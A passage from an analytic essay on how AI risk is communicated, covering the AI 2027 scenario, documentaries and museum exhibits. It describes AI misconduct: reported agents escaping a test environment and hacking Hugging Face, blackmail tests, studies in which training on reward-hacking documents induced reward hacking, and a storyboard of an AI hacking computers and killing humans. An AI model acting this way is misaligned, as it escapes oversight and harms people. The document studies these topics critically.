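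Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail. Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence, described earlier, draws on experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters how likely a breakdown in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in the following year. One group judged the breakdown alone, and another judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the breakdown. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together cannot be more likely than the breakdown alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the breakdown, which made it easier to imagine.

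Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives the chance of that exact story, not of disaster in general. An AI could become misaligned without any theft by China, and a company could ignore the evidence without a committee. The chance of some disaster is the sum over all such routes, which a reader cannot estimate from one scenario. Critics who multiply the steps to argue that the danger is tiny make the opposite mistake to the reader's, because they treat the chance of one route as the chance of them all.

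Leaving out unlikely events has its own drawback, since at least one of them may be likely to happen. The authors give the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None of them belongs in a story made of the most likely events, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66%. Any of them would delay AI, which is one reason the authors' median dates were later than the date in their title. Lifland similarly notes that an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month never appears in a story that always picks the most likely next month, but has about an even chance of happening over two years.

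AI 2027 defends its detail by arguing that a concrete story exposes gaps that a general claim hides. The best example is its own hopeful ending. Its writers tried for some time to write a version in which people had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find international politics that made it believable. The general claim that we should slow down until AI is safe leaves out what China would do in the meantime, which a story has to include.

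Readers can also find gaps in a detailed scenario. The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity in AI 2027 and could read about its own detection, does nothing while the company locks it out. Kokotajlo replied that he had thought of this and kept the scene because the AI might be weak at office politics or the committee might act before it noticed. His answer is not entirely convincing, but nobody could have asked the question about a bare statement that AI might escape control. The case for scenarios is strongest when other people write rival ones, and Lifland is disappointed that few have written good ones, though the project offered prizes.

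### Fiction taken as science

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI progress, objected that *AI 2027* was a work of fiction, not science. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. The website is open to this criticism because it has charts that update as the reader scrolls and supplements that contain mathematical models.

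According to Lifland, the story's year came first, from Kokotajlo's judgement, and the team finished its timing models late in the project. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken so much rewriting that they made few changes. The team used the models mainly to explain its reasoning, not to set the date.

The models also had faults. The authors had published two forecasts of when AI would outdo the best human coders, and the simpler one extended the trend in the length of task that AI could handle. Peter Johnson, an early critic, found that this forecast hardly depended on its starting point. It would have predicted human-level AI within a few years even if the best current system were "a sloth with an abacus", because the authors had assumed that each doubling in task length would come faster than the last. They agreed that they had modelled this crudely, but said that the problem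 had much less effect on their other forecast, which they had relied on more. Another critic, who writes as titotal, found further problems, including a published graph that did not match the model's typical output. The authors accepted some of these points and adjusted the model. Their July 2025 revisions moved the median forecast for superhuman coding a year and a half later.

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, doubted the speed of the last stage of AI 2027. The scenario estimates that people working without AI would need about a century to reach superintelligence, and it compresses most of this into a year. That requires every part of the research to become hundreds of times faster. If even 5% of the work could not speed up, the whole could never go more than 20 times faster. Its authors endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that an AI better than the best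 people at every research task would leave no slow human part. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold everything up, and that question remains unsettled.

Marcus is right that *AI 2027* is not a scientific result, but it is better described as a forecast in the form of a story than as fiction, because its writers have to say afterwards which parts came true. They also took bets on its accuracy. One opponent, the researcher Jan Kulveit, will receive $100 if the scenario proves less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story, and will pay $800 if it does not. The project needs only an 11% chance of winning for this to be a fair bet, so taking it shows little confidence, but it does commit the writers to a judgement by named outsiders in April 2028. Readers can be misled if they trust the scenario's illustrations as much as its trends.

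### Whether a race story encourages the race

A reader who fears China can finish *AI 2027* wanting America to go faster. In the story, the main argument made in the committee for continuing is that China is two months behind, and in the hopeful ending OpenBrain has time because of its lead. Vance's question about whether China would also pause fits this reading, though he may not have got the idea from the scenario. This objection to the scenario is somewhat stronger because China's government has not merged its AI projects as it does in the story, so *AI 2027* appears to exaggerate the pressure on the people who make the fatal decision.

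Their defence is that the winners also die in the race ending, so a reader who follows the plot should conclude that beating China with a misaligned AI is no victory. Researchers could easily test which of the two lessons people take by randomly giving Americans the race ending, the slowdown ending or an unrelated text, then asking whether they would prefer a faster programme, a pause or a deal with China. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

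*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by six people including Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, sets out a practical response to AI risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list, not another prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree to ban rapid self-improvement by AI, publish what happens in their research data centres, and let other companies and countries catch up. Each side could also disable the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power that matters is in large sites that are hard to conceal, and that equipment for checking them would cost a few billion dollars at first.

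The plan is the kind of answer that was missing when Vance asked his question. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, it would carry about a 15% risk of catastrophe. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have already dismissed it.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, argues in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that stories of a threat that dwarfs all others and needs immediate action also steer funding. One of its examples is the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research focused on alignment. That figure does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or surveillance.

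### Stories in the training data

Some critics told the authors that by writing about a treacherous AI they might help to create one. As with the blackmail tests described earlier, the worry is that a model continues the stories in its training text. If most stories about superintelligence end with it turning on people, a model that comes to see itself as a superintelligence might do the same. The authors partly accept this, and say in the scenario that science fiction tropes do appear in real AI behaviour. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* explains why this does not trouble them much.

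*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, tested whether descriptions of a misbehaving AI can make a model misbehave. The researchers wrote artificial documents about an AI that often cheats by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, but gave no instructions for cheating. A model trained on these documents cheated more, and a model trained on documents describing an honest AI cheated less. But the AI Futures Project points out that the cheating fell steeply after every kind of later training that dealt with the model's behaviour. It concludes that the effect needs unusual conditions, in which such descriptions are very prominent in the training text and developers do little to correct the behaviour afterwards.

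For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch, varying the text about AI in the training data. They then asked the models to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary text picked the misaligned one 45% of the time. Extra documents about misbehaving AI raised this to 51%, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

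These models are tiny by current standards, and picking an answer to a question is very different from sabotaging a laboratory. A single new warning also seems to do little harm, since a large amount of extra frightening text added only six points to the effect of ordinary text. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect. On that evidence, developers who worry about *AI 2027* would gain more by adding such documents to their training data, or by leaving the scenario out, than by asking people to stop writing warnings. The Future of Life Institute's hopeful stories might then be more useful as training data than as reading for people, though Tice and colleagues used text produced for the purpose, not prize-winning fiction.

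## Documentaries, and the charge that warnings advertise the industry

A reader of *AI 2027* can object that Agent-4 is invented. Documentary makers avoid that objection by filming real people, but they have to decide whom to film and how hard to question them. The main recent example is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Some critics say it advertises the industry it warns about.

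### The film and its campaign

Roher was expecting his first child when he became anxious about AI, and he asks many of his interviewees whether this is a good time to have one. Muldowney and Bender's *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026) divides his interviews into roughly four groups. He begins with people who expect disaster, including Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. After his wife says she needs him to find hope, he talks to enthusiasts. He then looks for people who can help him steer between the two extremes, and concludes that the heads of the AI companies hold all the power. Finally he interviews the heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Elon Musk agreed to an interview but never showed up.

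Roher ends as an "apocaloptimist", someone who takes the dangers seriously but thinks people can still shape what happens. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* recommends the film to people who occasionally use chatbots and don't know why the technology is controversial. The reviewer wanted to hear more from industry critics such as the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, who appears only briefly.

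The film has been tied to a campaign from the start. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, approached the producers after ChatGPT came out. They watched his presentation *The AI Dilemma* and decided to make their next film about AI. The film ends with Harris's call to action and a QR code that links to a website. Center for Humane Technology's page *The AI Doc* offers people who have just seen the film a discussion guide, a policy report and a movement to join. The activists who gained most from *The Day After* had prepared in similar ways.

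The campaign has seven principles, including safety tests before release, a legal duty of care for AI companies, protection for meaningful work, and limits that countries agree on. None of them mentions extinction, although the film opens with people who predict it. The message tests described earlier suggest that extinction is the least persuasive subject and that the campaign has chosen more persuasive ones.

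### How many people saw it

*The AI Doc* reached few people in cinemas. It took $646,020 from 786 cinemas on its opening weekend and $1,271,825 over two weeks, according to The Numbers. At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 people, or one American adult in 2,500. Even if the film had changed the mind of everyone who bought a ticket, no national poll could have detected it.

Most viewers have probably seen *The AI Doc* at home. It became available to rent in April, and Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release*, reported that Netflix would stream it in the United States for ten months from 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology, in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), said that hundreds of millions of people could now see the film. Hoping for "massive public pressure", it asked supporters to share the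 film with five people and host a screening.

Netflix has apparently not published a viewing figure for *The AI Doc*. The film is not on Netflix's worldwide list of the ten most-watched English-language films for the week ending 20 September, reproduced in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). The tenth film on that list had 2.2 million views, so *The AI Doc* had fewer than that in its first six days. Netflix offered it only in the United States, so it may have done better among Americans than its absence from a worldwide list suggests.

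There seems to be no survey of the film's viewers either. The closest substitute is the survey from the Harvard event with Soares, where nearly everyone in the audience agreed, before he spoke, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% agreed. People leaving a screening of *The AI Doc* would probably be just as unrepresentative.

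### Why its effect is hard to isolate

Even a good national survey would have trouble separating the film's effect from that of the news. In July, between the film's cinema and Netflix releases, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Warnings from people inside the industry, lawsuits against AI companies and arguments in Congress kept AI in the news through September. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview with Roher and Harris on 8 October, began with an introduction that mentioned the hacks and other incidents that had alarmed people since the film's release. Roher said he was "really scared", but the summer's news may have contributed to his fear along with his interviews with experts.

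Netflix then released a second documentary, *AI Gone Wild*, on 12 October. It reconstructs the Hugging Face breach and is part of a series of quickly made films about current events. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took about 17,000 actions on the company's systems over two days. The Futon Critic gives *AI Gone Wild* 5.1 million views in its first week, more than twice the most that *The AI Doc* could have had. Netflix calculates views by dividing hours watched by the length of the programme, which makes it easier for a short film to reach a high number. Still, an opinion poll in late October would have included many more people who had just seen *AI Gone Wild* than had just seen *The AI Doc*.

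*AI Gone Wild* also has a problem with accuracy. The filmmakers took the agents' behaviour from a report by METR, which tests AI systems, but used AI to generate the agents' voices and tried to convey emotion. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appears in the film, but according to Benchmark.pl's *Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa* (2026) he complained that it distorted the attack to frighten people. His company depends on people being comfortable with openly shared AI models, so he has an interest in a calmer account, but he also knows better than most people what happened on his company's systems. Even if every action on screen is accurate, voices that argue and exclaim may well make viewers think the agents had feelings.

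### The Social Dilemma as a model

Harris told the Associated Press he hoped *The AI Doc* would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* and *The Social Dilemma* had done for their subjects. *The Social Dilemma* (2020) is a Netflix documentary with some acted scenes in which Harris and other former technology workers explain how social media companies hold people's attention. In a podcast interview quoted in Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?*, he said 150 million people in 190 countries had seen it. If that figure is roughly right, the film reached far more people than *The AI Doc* has.

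Whether *The Social Dilemma* changed policy is much less clear. The law that best matches its message is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates the systems that recommend posts and videos. The European Commission proposed the act in December 2020, three months after the film reached Netflix, but it had held a public consultation on the law before the film's release there. In the United States, Harris had testified to the Senate in 2019, so he had access to lawmakers before the film came out. In July 2024 the Senate passed a bill to protect children online, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it that year.

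Australia went further, and in 2024 passed a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. But Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who began the push for the ban, has said he acted after his wife read Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. Between the release of *The Social Dilemma* and the ban, a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, had also leaked the company's own research on its effects on teenagers. The film may have made legislators and parents readier to listen to Haugen and Haidt. That would be useful, though it is a smaller effect than changing a law, and there is no good evidence even for that.

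### How a warning could work as an advertisement

Critics who say that films like *The AI Doc* advertise the industry are usually making three claims:

1. A warning that AI could destroy humanity implies that AI is enormously powerful, which is what the companies want investors and customers to believe.
2. People who are arguing about extinction pay less attention to the harms that AI already does.
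3. Company leaders who repeat the warnings come across as sober guides, so the public and officials look to them for the answer.

Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the industry, makes all these claims in one form or another. She regretted giving Roher an interview for the film. Muldowney and Bender call the film hype "of the doomer-booster variety", meaning that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise share a belief in machines that do not exist. They complain that Roher let his interviewees' claims go unchecked. One interviewee said that AI can produce images "from scratch", when it can do so only because developers trained it on enormous numbers of existing images.

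Muldowney and Bender also cite a report in *Variety* that the public relations teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed by the film. This is fair evidence that the companies did not feel threatened by it, but it does not show that audiences trusted the companies afterwards. Engadget's reviewer thought the film might instead lead more people to question the value of AI, though neither prediction is based on a survey of viewers.

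Other viewers had the same complaint. One reviewer wrote that the first half resembled "an overlong advertisement for the technology". Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* describes a screening in May, after which a panel of professors agreed that the film amplified hype and anxiety. They thought this helped AI companies win investment, contracts and users. But the professors also had a large audience, and they spent much of the discussion on inequality, regulation and students' reliance on chatbots. A film that barely covers present harms can therefore still start a conversation about them if the screening includes a suitable panel.

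The claim about power is weaker than it was in January. A warning is misleading advertising only if it exaggerates what AI can do. Muldowney and Bender described the systems that the film's interviewees fear as "imaginary", but by the end of July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment and broken into another company. Descriptions of that breach make the agents sound capable because they were. The advertising claim is still reasonable for interviewees who go well beyond the evidence, such as the one who said that AI can find the patterns of the entire universe.

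### The charge of false balance

Some critics think the film is too hard on AI. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes in the Techdirt article *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that Roher treats people with extreme views as the equals of serious scientists. She objects that viewers never learn that Yudkowsky has said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, or that Connor Leahy, another pessimist in the film, wants a 20-year pause in AI development. She adds that Harris appears as a moderate between two camps, although the Future of Life Institute gave his organisation $500,000 for policy work and messaging on existential risk.

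Viewers would have been better off with this information. But her charge of false balance is too strong, because the people in the film who take extinction seriously include Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work that modern AI depends on. A film that left out people like him would also mislead its audience about what experts think.

Weiss-Blatt makes a better case on three specific statements that Roher does not challenge:

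- Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research says that Anthropic's model learned to blackmail "on its own". Nobody set out to teach it blackmail, but in the test described earlier the researchers had revised the set-up repeatedly before the model behaved this way.
- Leahy says that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI, as Weiss-Blatt notes. Leahy's comparison makes more sense if he meant inspections before a product goes on sale.
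- The journalist Karen Hao warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt replies that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, against 29 billion for the county's golf courses. She adds that Hao had to correct a water figure in her own book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

Hao criticises the AI companies and her claim concerns a present harm, so the film's lack of fact-checking does not favour only the people who predict extinction. Muldowney and Bender, who disagree with Weiss-Blatt about almost everything else, also fault Roher for not checking facts.

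### A money grab

In September 2026, several Republican senators used a version of the advertising objection against regulation, in response to warnings from inside the industry rather than to the film. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate commerce committee, accused "giant companies" of asking for government control to keep out competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said that businesses that asked him for regulation when he was governor had wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell, and said there was no need to slow down because China was not.

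The senators and Bender agree that the warnings serve the companies. Bender wants the public to pay attention to the damage AI does now, which would probably mean more rules, whereas the senators had found a reason to do less. When campaigners against the AI companies tell the public that the warnings are a sales pitch, opponents of regulation are likely to repeat the claim.

The senators' suspicion is reasonable in one respect. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams, so rules that burden everyone equally hurt small rivals more. But large companies have also opposed some of the rules that the warnings led to. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the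 largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported it, while technology trade groups opposed it.

This history counts against the idea that warnings are a plot to obtain regulation. It counts less against the objection that warnings advertise the industry, since a company could benefit from a reputation for building powerful machines and still lobby against any law that followed.

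Defenders of the film also point out that many of the people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence, which would destroy the companies' main business, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI. This is a good answer to anyone who says they are insincere, but their warnings could still help the companies by attracting investors, whatever they intended. To find out, somebody would have to measure whether people who watch the film become more willing to use, buy or invest in AI. The studies of warnings described earlier mostly measured fear and support for rules, and the Doomsday extracts lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society. Advertising normally aims to raise that opinion, though investors may react differently from the public.

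### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The claim about distraction has been tested the most. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial assumed that existential risk and AI's present harms compete for attention. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, disputes the editorial and quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive.

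Hoes and Gilardi tested this assumption on individuals in the three experiments mentioned earlier. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in Britain and the United States that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to see either five headlines with short introductions or none. The headlines were about catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

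Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and by a smaller, uncertain amount in the third. Whichever headlines they had seen, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

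One result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few stray results are to be expected.

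The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least for a few minutes afterwards. But participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas legislators and funders have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

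*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at politics and finds the distraction argument, that warnings about extinction displace work on present harms, largely unsupported. It cites California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed several laws on present problems such as deepfakes. Attention to immediate harms has also grown in some areas alongside talk of extinction. Critics could answer that it might have grown faster without that talk, and we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Still, anyone who makes the distraction argument should be able to name a law or budget that suffered, and examples are hard to find.

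### Ghost in the Machine

Critics such as Bender would rather people saw *Ghost in the Machine* (2026). Its director, Valerie Veatch, began it after OpenAI invited her and other artists to try Sora, its video generator. The racist and sexist videos it produced horrified her, as did OpenAI's lack of interest when the artists raised the problem. She interviewed about three dozen experts and searched archives for the origins of the technology.

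The film premiered at Sundance in the same week as *The AI Doc*. Veatch traces AI back through the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name to statisticians of the 19th and early 20th centuries, several of whom promoted eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population through selective breeding. She then turns to the exploitative labour and environmental damage behind current systems. She holds the owners of AI companies responsible for these harms, which are already happening and don't depend on a machine escaping human control.

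Muldowney and Bender praise *Ghost in the Machine* as well researched and think it leaves viewers better informed. Bender appears in the film, so she is not a neutral judge, and nobody has published a test of what viewers learned from either film. One reviewer called *Ghost in the Machine* behind the times. Muldowney and Bender reply that history does not go out of date when companies change their marketing. That is true of the film's account of eugenics, but history is less helpful for judging what AI can do now, since many founders of modern statistics held repellent views and their methods still work.

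*Ghost in the Machine* also lacks the interviews with company heads that made *The AI Doc* newsworthy. That protects it from the charge of presenting them as sober guides, but probably makes it harder to sell. Engadget reported in March that the film would open in cinemas in the summer and air on the American public broadcaster PBS in the autumn. A free broadcast could reach people who would never buy a ticket for a film about AI, which is the audience that Meyer wanted for *The Day After*. They would learn about underpaid workers and biased software, but not why some of the people who build AI are afraid of it.

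## Museums and artworks about AI

Museums differ in which dangers of AI they emphasize, much as the two documentaries that premiered at Sundance do. Most curators who take up the subject focus on harms that people already suffer, such as surveillance and badly paid data work. Only one museum, a small one in San Francisco, seems to have made human extinction its subject. Reporters and critics have covered both kinds of exhibition, but hardly anyone has studied their visitors.

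### The Misalignment Museum

The Misalignment Museum opened in March 2023 in the Mission District, about a mile from OpenAI's headquarters. Its curator, Audrey Kim, had become interested in AI safety while working at Cruise, a self-driving car company, and she put the exhibition together in four months. She imagined a future in which an AI seizes most of the world to get more computing power and kills almost everybody, then realises its mistake and creates the museum as a memorial. Passers-by could read the AI's apology, "Sorry for killing most of humanity", through the window.

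According to Euronews' *'Sorry for killing most of humanity'*, Kim told AFP that discussions of AI safety had stayed within "niche intellectual circles on Twitter", and she wanted to open them to the general public. Mission Local (2023) reported that she also hoped people in the technology industry would think harder about the consequences of their work.

*Paperclip Embrace* is a sculpture of two people holding each other. USA Art News reports that the artists, a collective called the Pier Group, made it from more than 15,000 paperclips and some concrete. They copied their own 72-foot sculpture, which burned at the Burning Man festival in 2014. They gave the hands extra fingers because AI image generators of the time often got hands wrong.

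The paperclips refer to a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In it, programmers give a superintelligent machine the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine would resist any attempt to change the goal, because with a different one it would make fewer paperclips. It would kill everyone, because people could switch it off and because it could turn their atoms into paperclips. Bostrom's point was that a machine could be extremely intelligent without sharing any human motives, so its makers could not rely on it to work out what they really wanted.

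The ending of the museum's own story contradicts this. Michael posted the original 19-step storyboard, from 2022, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. In it, companies ignore early warnings, politicians act too slowly, and a firm unintentionally builds an AI that rapidly improves itself. The AI hacks into other computers for resources. People turn off computers to stop it, but this also takes down most of their infrastructure, and they suffer. The AI survives in remote and heavily secured places, takes more computers by force, and decides that all humans are a threat. At step 17 it becomes intelligent enough to see that killing people is unethical, since they are no longer dangerous. It improves the survivors' lives and opens the museum.

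Most of this gives a fuller threat model than most films do. The steps about turning off computers are especially useful because they explain why pulling the plug might fail or cost too much, whereas film heroes often end the danger by disabling one object. Step 17 is the weak point. One commenter on the forum objected that greater intelligence does not by itself produce better values, which is the lesson of the paperclips. Another doubted that principle but still found the step far-fetched. A visitor who took the premise seriously could conclude that a superintelligence would eventually come to its senses.

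The gallery seems to have shown little of the middle of the storyboard. Reporters described the apology, the paperclips and tributes to people who gave early warnings, which match the first three steps. They mentioned no works about the negligent companies, the slow politicians or the attempt to turn the AI off, though they may have overlooked a wall text.

Many of the other works dealt with different risks. In *Spambots*, mechanical arms attached to cans of Spam typed out AI-generated prose. *Infinite Conversation* was an endless fake discussion between the film director Werner Herzog and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, built to show how easily anyone can now imitate a voice. Kim put the darker works on the lower floor, beneath Dante's "Abandon all hope, ye who enter here", and the more hopeful ones upstairs.

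### Jokes about extinction

Kim doubted the plot of her own exhibition. In a CNBC interview republished by NBC New York, she said it was "highly unlikely" that an AI would extract her atoms to make paperclips, though she could see many other destructive outcomes. She also said she did not want to dictate an opinion. Her honesty probably reassured visitors who would have resisted a lecture, but it also let them treat the whole exhibition as a joke, which, according to the ridicule objection, people will do with AI risk anyway.

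Whether the humour trivialised the danger depends on the joke. Two robot vacuum cleaners with brooms attached shuffled around the room, a reference to Disney's *Fantasia*, where enchanted brooms keep fetching water because the apprentice who started them cannot stop them. Anyone who remembers the cartoon already knows the idea of a machine that follows an order too well, so the joke helps explain misalignment, whereas the apology is funnier but teaches the wrong lesson.

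Some jokes were only for insiders. A bathtub full of pasta alluded to a 2021 blog post about an AI that could automate science, a process the post abbreviated to PASTA. The CNBC reporter needed an explanation, but other visitors understood the joke, which suggests that many visitors came from the circles Kim wanted to reach beyond.

One installation, *Church of GPT*, invited people to kneel at an altar and talk to a chatbot with a booming voice. When a reporter asked what to call it, it answered that its power was "not to be taken lightly". Two people behind him tried and failed to talk it into ignoring its instructions. They were having fun, but they were evidently also thinking about how the system worked and looking for a way to make it misbehave, as a safety tester would.

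Visitors gave Mission Local a wide range of views on opening night. One technology worker was excited about AI and "OK right now", but told the reporter to ask him again in five years. Another said, half joking, that humans were only an incubator for the next intelligence. A visitor with a master's degree in computer engineering thought it reasonable to be worried but hard to be, "because it's very far away". None of them said that the museum had changed their mind, though the article does not suggest that the reporter asked. The hundred tickets for the opening had sold out in two days, so these visitors were probably keener than most.

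People who worked on AI at Microsoft, Google and Nvidia praised the exhibition online, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shared pictures of the art. That June, Andreessen published an essay dismissing the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity, so he could clearly enjoy the works without accepting the threat model. The museum was approachable, at least to people in the industry, but there is no evidence that it persuaded them.

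### What became of the museum

An anonymous donor paid for the first run, so outsiders can't tell whether the donor had an interest in the message. The venture capital firm Factorial Funds also committed $250,000 on opening night. Kim hoped to raise $2.5 million by 1 May 2023, when the exhibition was due to close, and to find a larger, permanent home. After it closed, some of the works went on private display in the Salesforce Tower, a San Francisco office block, while she looked for funding.

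The museum next moved to Thrive City, the shopping and leisure plaza around the Golden State Warriors' basketball arena. Chase Center's *Thrive City Announces Misalignment Museum Grand Opening* (2023) described a fundraiser there with AI-generated cocktails and a DJ set by the musician Grimes, and called the museum "family and pet friendly". The second run lasted from 21 September to 19 November, according to Funcheap's *SF's AI-Themed "Misalignment Museum" Opening at Thrive City (Sept. 21-Nov. 19)*, and entry was free. A later Chase Center page announced that the museum had closed temporarily and would reopen in 2025. Kim does not appear to have found the permanent building she wanted.

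The museum's stated purpose also became less political. When it opened, Boing Boing (2023) quoted its hope of inspiring "thoughtful collaboration, appropriate regulatory environment, and progress". The version on the arena's website mentions collaboration and progress but not regulation. The arena's staff may only have wanted to shorten the text. By then the museum was an attraction between a cupcake shop and a wine bar, and the new wording gave visitors no hint of what officials might do.

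### Data, labour and surveillance

Three years before Kim's exhibition, the de Young, a much larger San Francisco museum, presented AI without a takeover story in *Uncanny Valley: Being Human in the Age of AI*. The exhibition ran from February 2020 to March 2021, although the pandemic closed the museum for much of that time. Its title comes from the Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori, who suggested in 1970 that people grow uneasy with robots that look almost human. The curator, Claudia Schmuckli, wanted to move the discussion away from humanlike machines. The announcement published by e-flux attributes the unease to software that records what people do, predicts what they will do next, and uses the predictions to steer what they buy and believe.

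The fourteen artists and groups included Hito Steyerl, Stephanie Dinkins and the research group Forensic Architecture. Trevor Paglen, an American artist who photographs and examines surveillance systems, showed a wall of more than 3,000 police mugshots. They came from a government collection that scientists had used in facial recognition research, and nobody had asked the people pictured for permission. A work like this doesn't need to depict an imaginary future, because the photographs are part of the system it criticises.

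Schmuckli's approach also has drawbacks. The announcement blames "algorithmic psy-ops" for the return of extremist and racist ideas to politics, a much firmer claim than most researchers who study social media would make. Phrases such as "gradient statistical (mis)representation" are also at least as hard for outsiders to understand as a bathtub of pasta.

Charitable foundations and wealthy individuals paid for most of the exhibition. The Lisa & Douglas Goldman Fund was the main sponsor. The Andy Warhol Foundation, Deutsche Bank and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation also contributed. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, and his wife were among the smaller donors. The museum still described social media as addictive, so taking money from the technology industry does not always soften the criticism.

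### ImageNet Roulette

Paglen and Kate Crawford, the researcher who co-created *Anatomy of an AI System*, made the artwork with the strongest claim to have changed an AI system. The work targeted ImageNet, a database of about 14 million labelled pictures that researchers at Princeton and Stanford launched in 2009. ImageNet played a large part in the rise of modern image recognition. Its makers took their labels from WordNet, a dictionary-like database begun in the 1980s, used search engines to find matching pictures, and paid about 50,000 online workers to remove the wrong ones.

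WordNet contains words for people that nobody should attach to a stranger's photograph. Some are slurs, and others describe things a photograph cannot show, such as being a debtor or a philanthropist. The method also produced stereotypes. Most pictures for "Bahamian" showed people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

For *ImageNet Roulette*, released in September 2019, the artists trained a model on these labels and let anyone upload a photograph to see how it would classify them. In *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, published in WIRED, Barber (2019) reported that the model labelled him "a person of no influence" and labelled others as rape suspects or gave them racist labels. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a provocation that let the training data "speak for itself". It also appeared in *Training Humans*, Crawford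 and Paglen's exhibition at Fondazione Prada's gallery in Milan.

Within days, ImageNet's owners announced that they would remove 600,040 pictures of people. Hyperallergic's *600,000 Images Removed from AI Database After Art Project Exposes Racist Bias* shows in its headline how easily readers could take one event for the cause of the other. The owners' account, in Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, puts the decision much earlier:

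| Date | Event |
|---|---|
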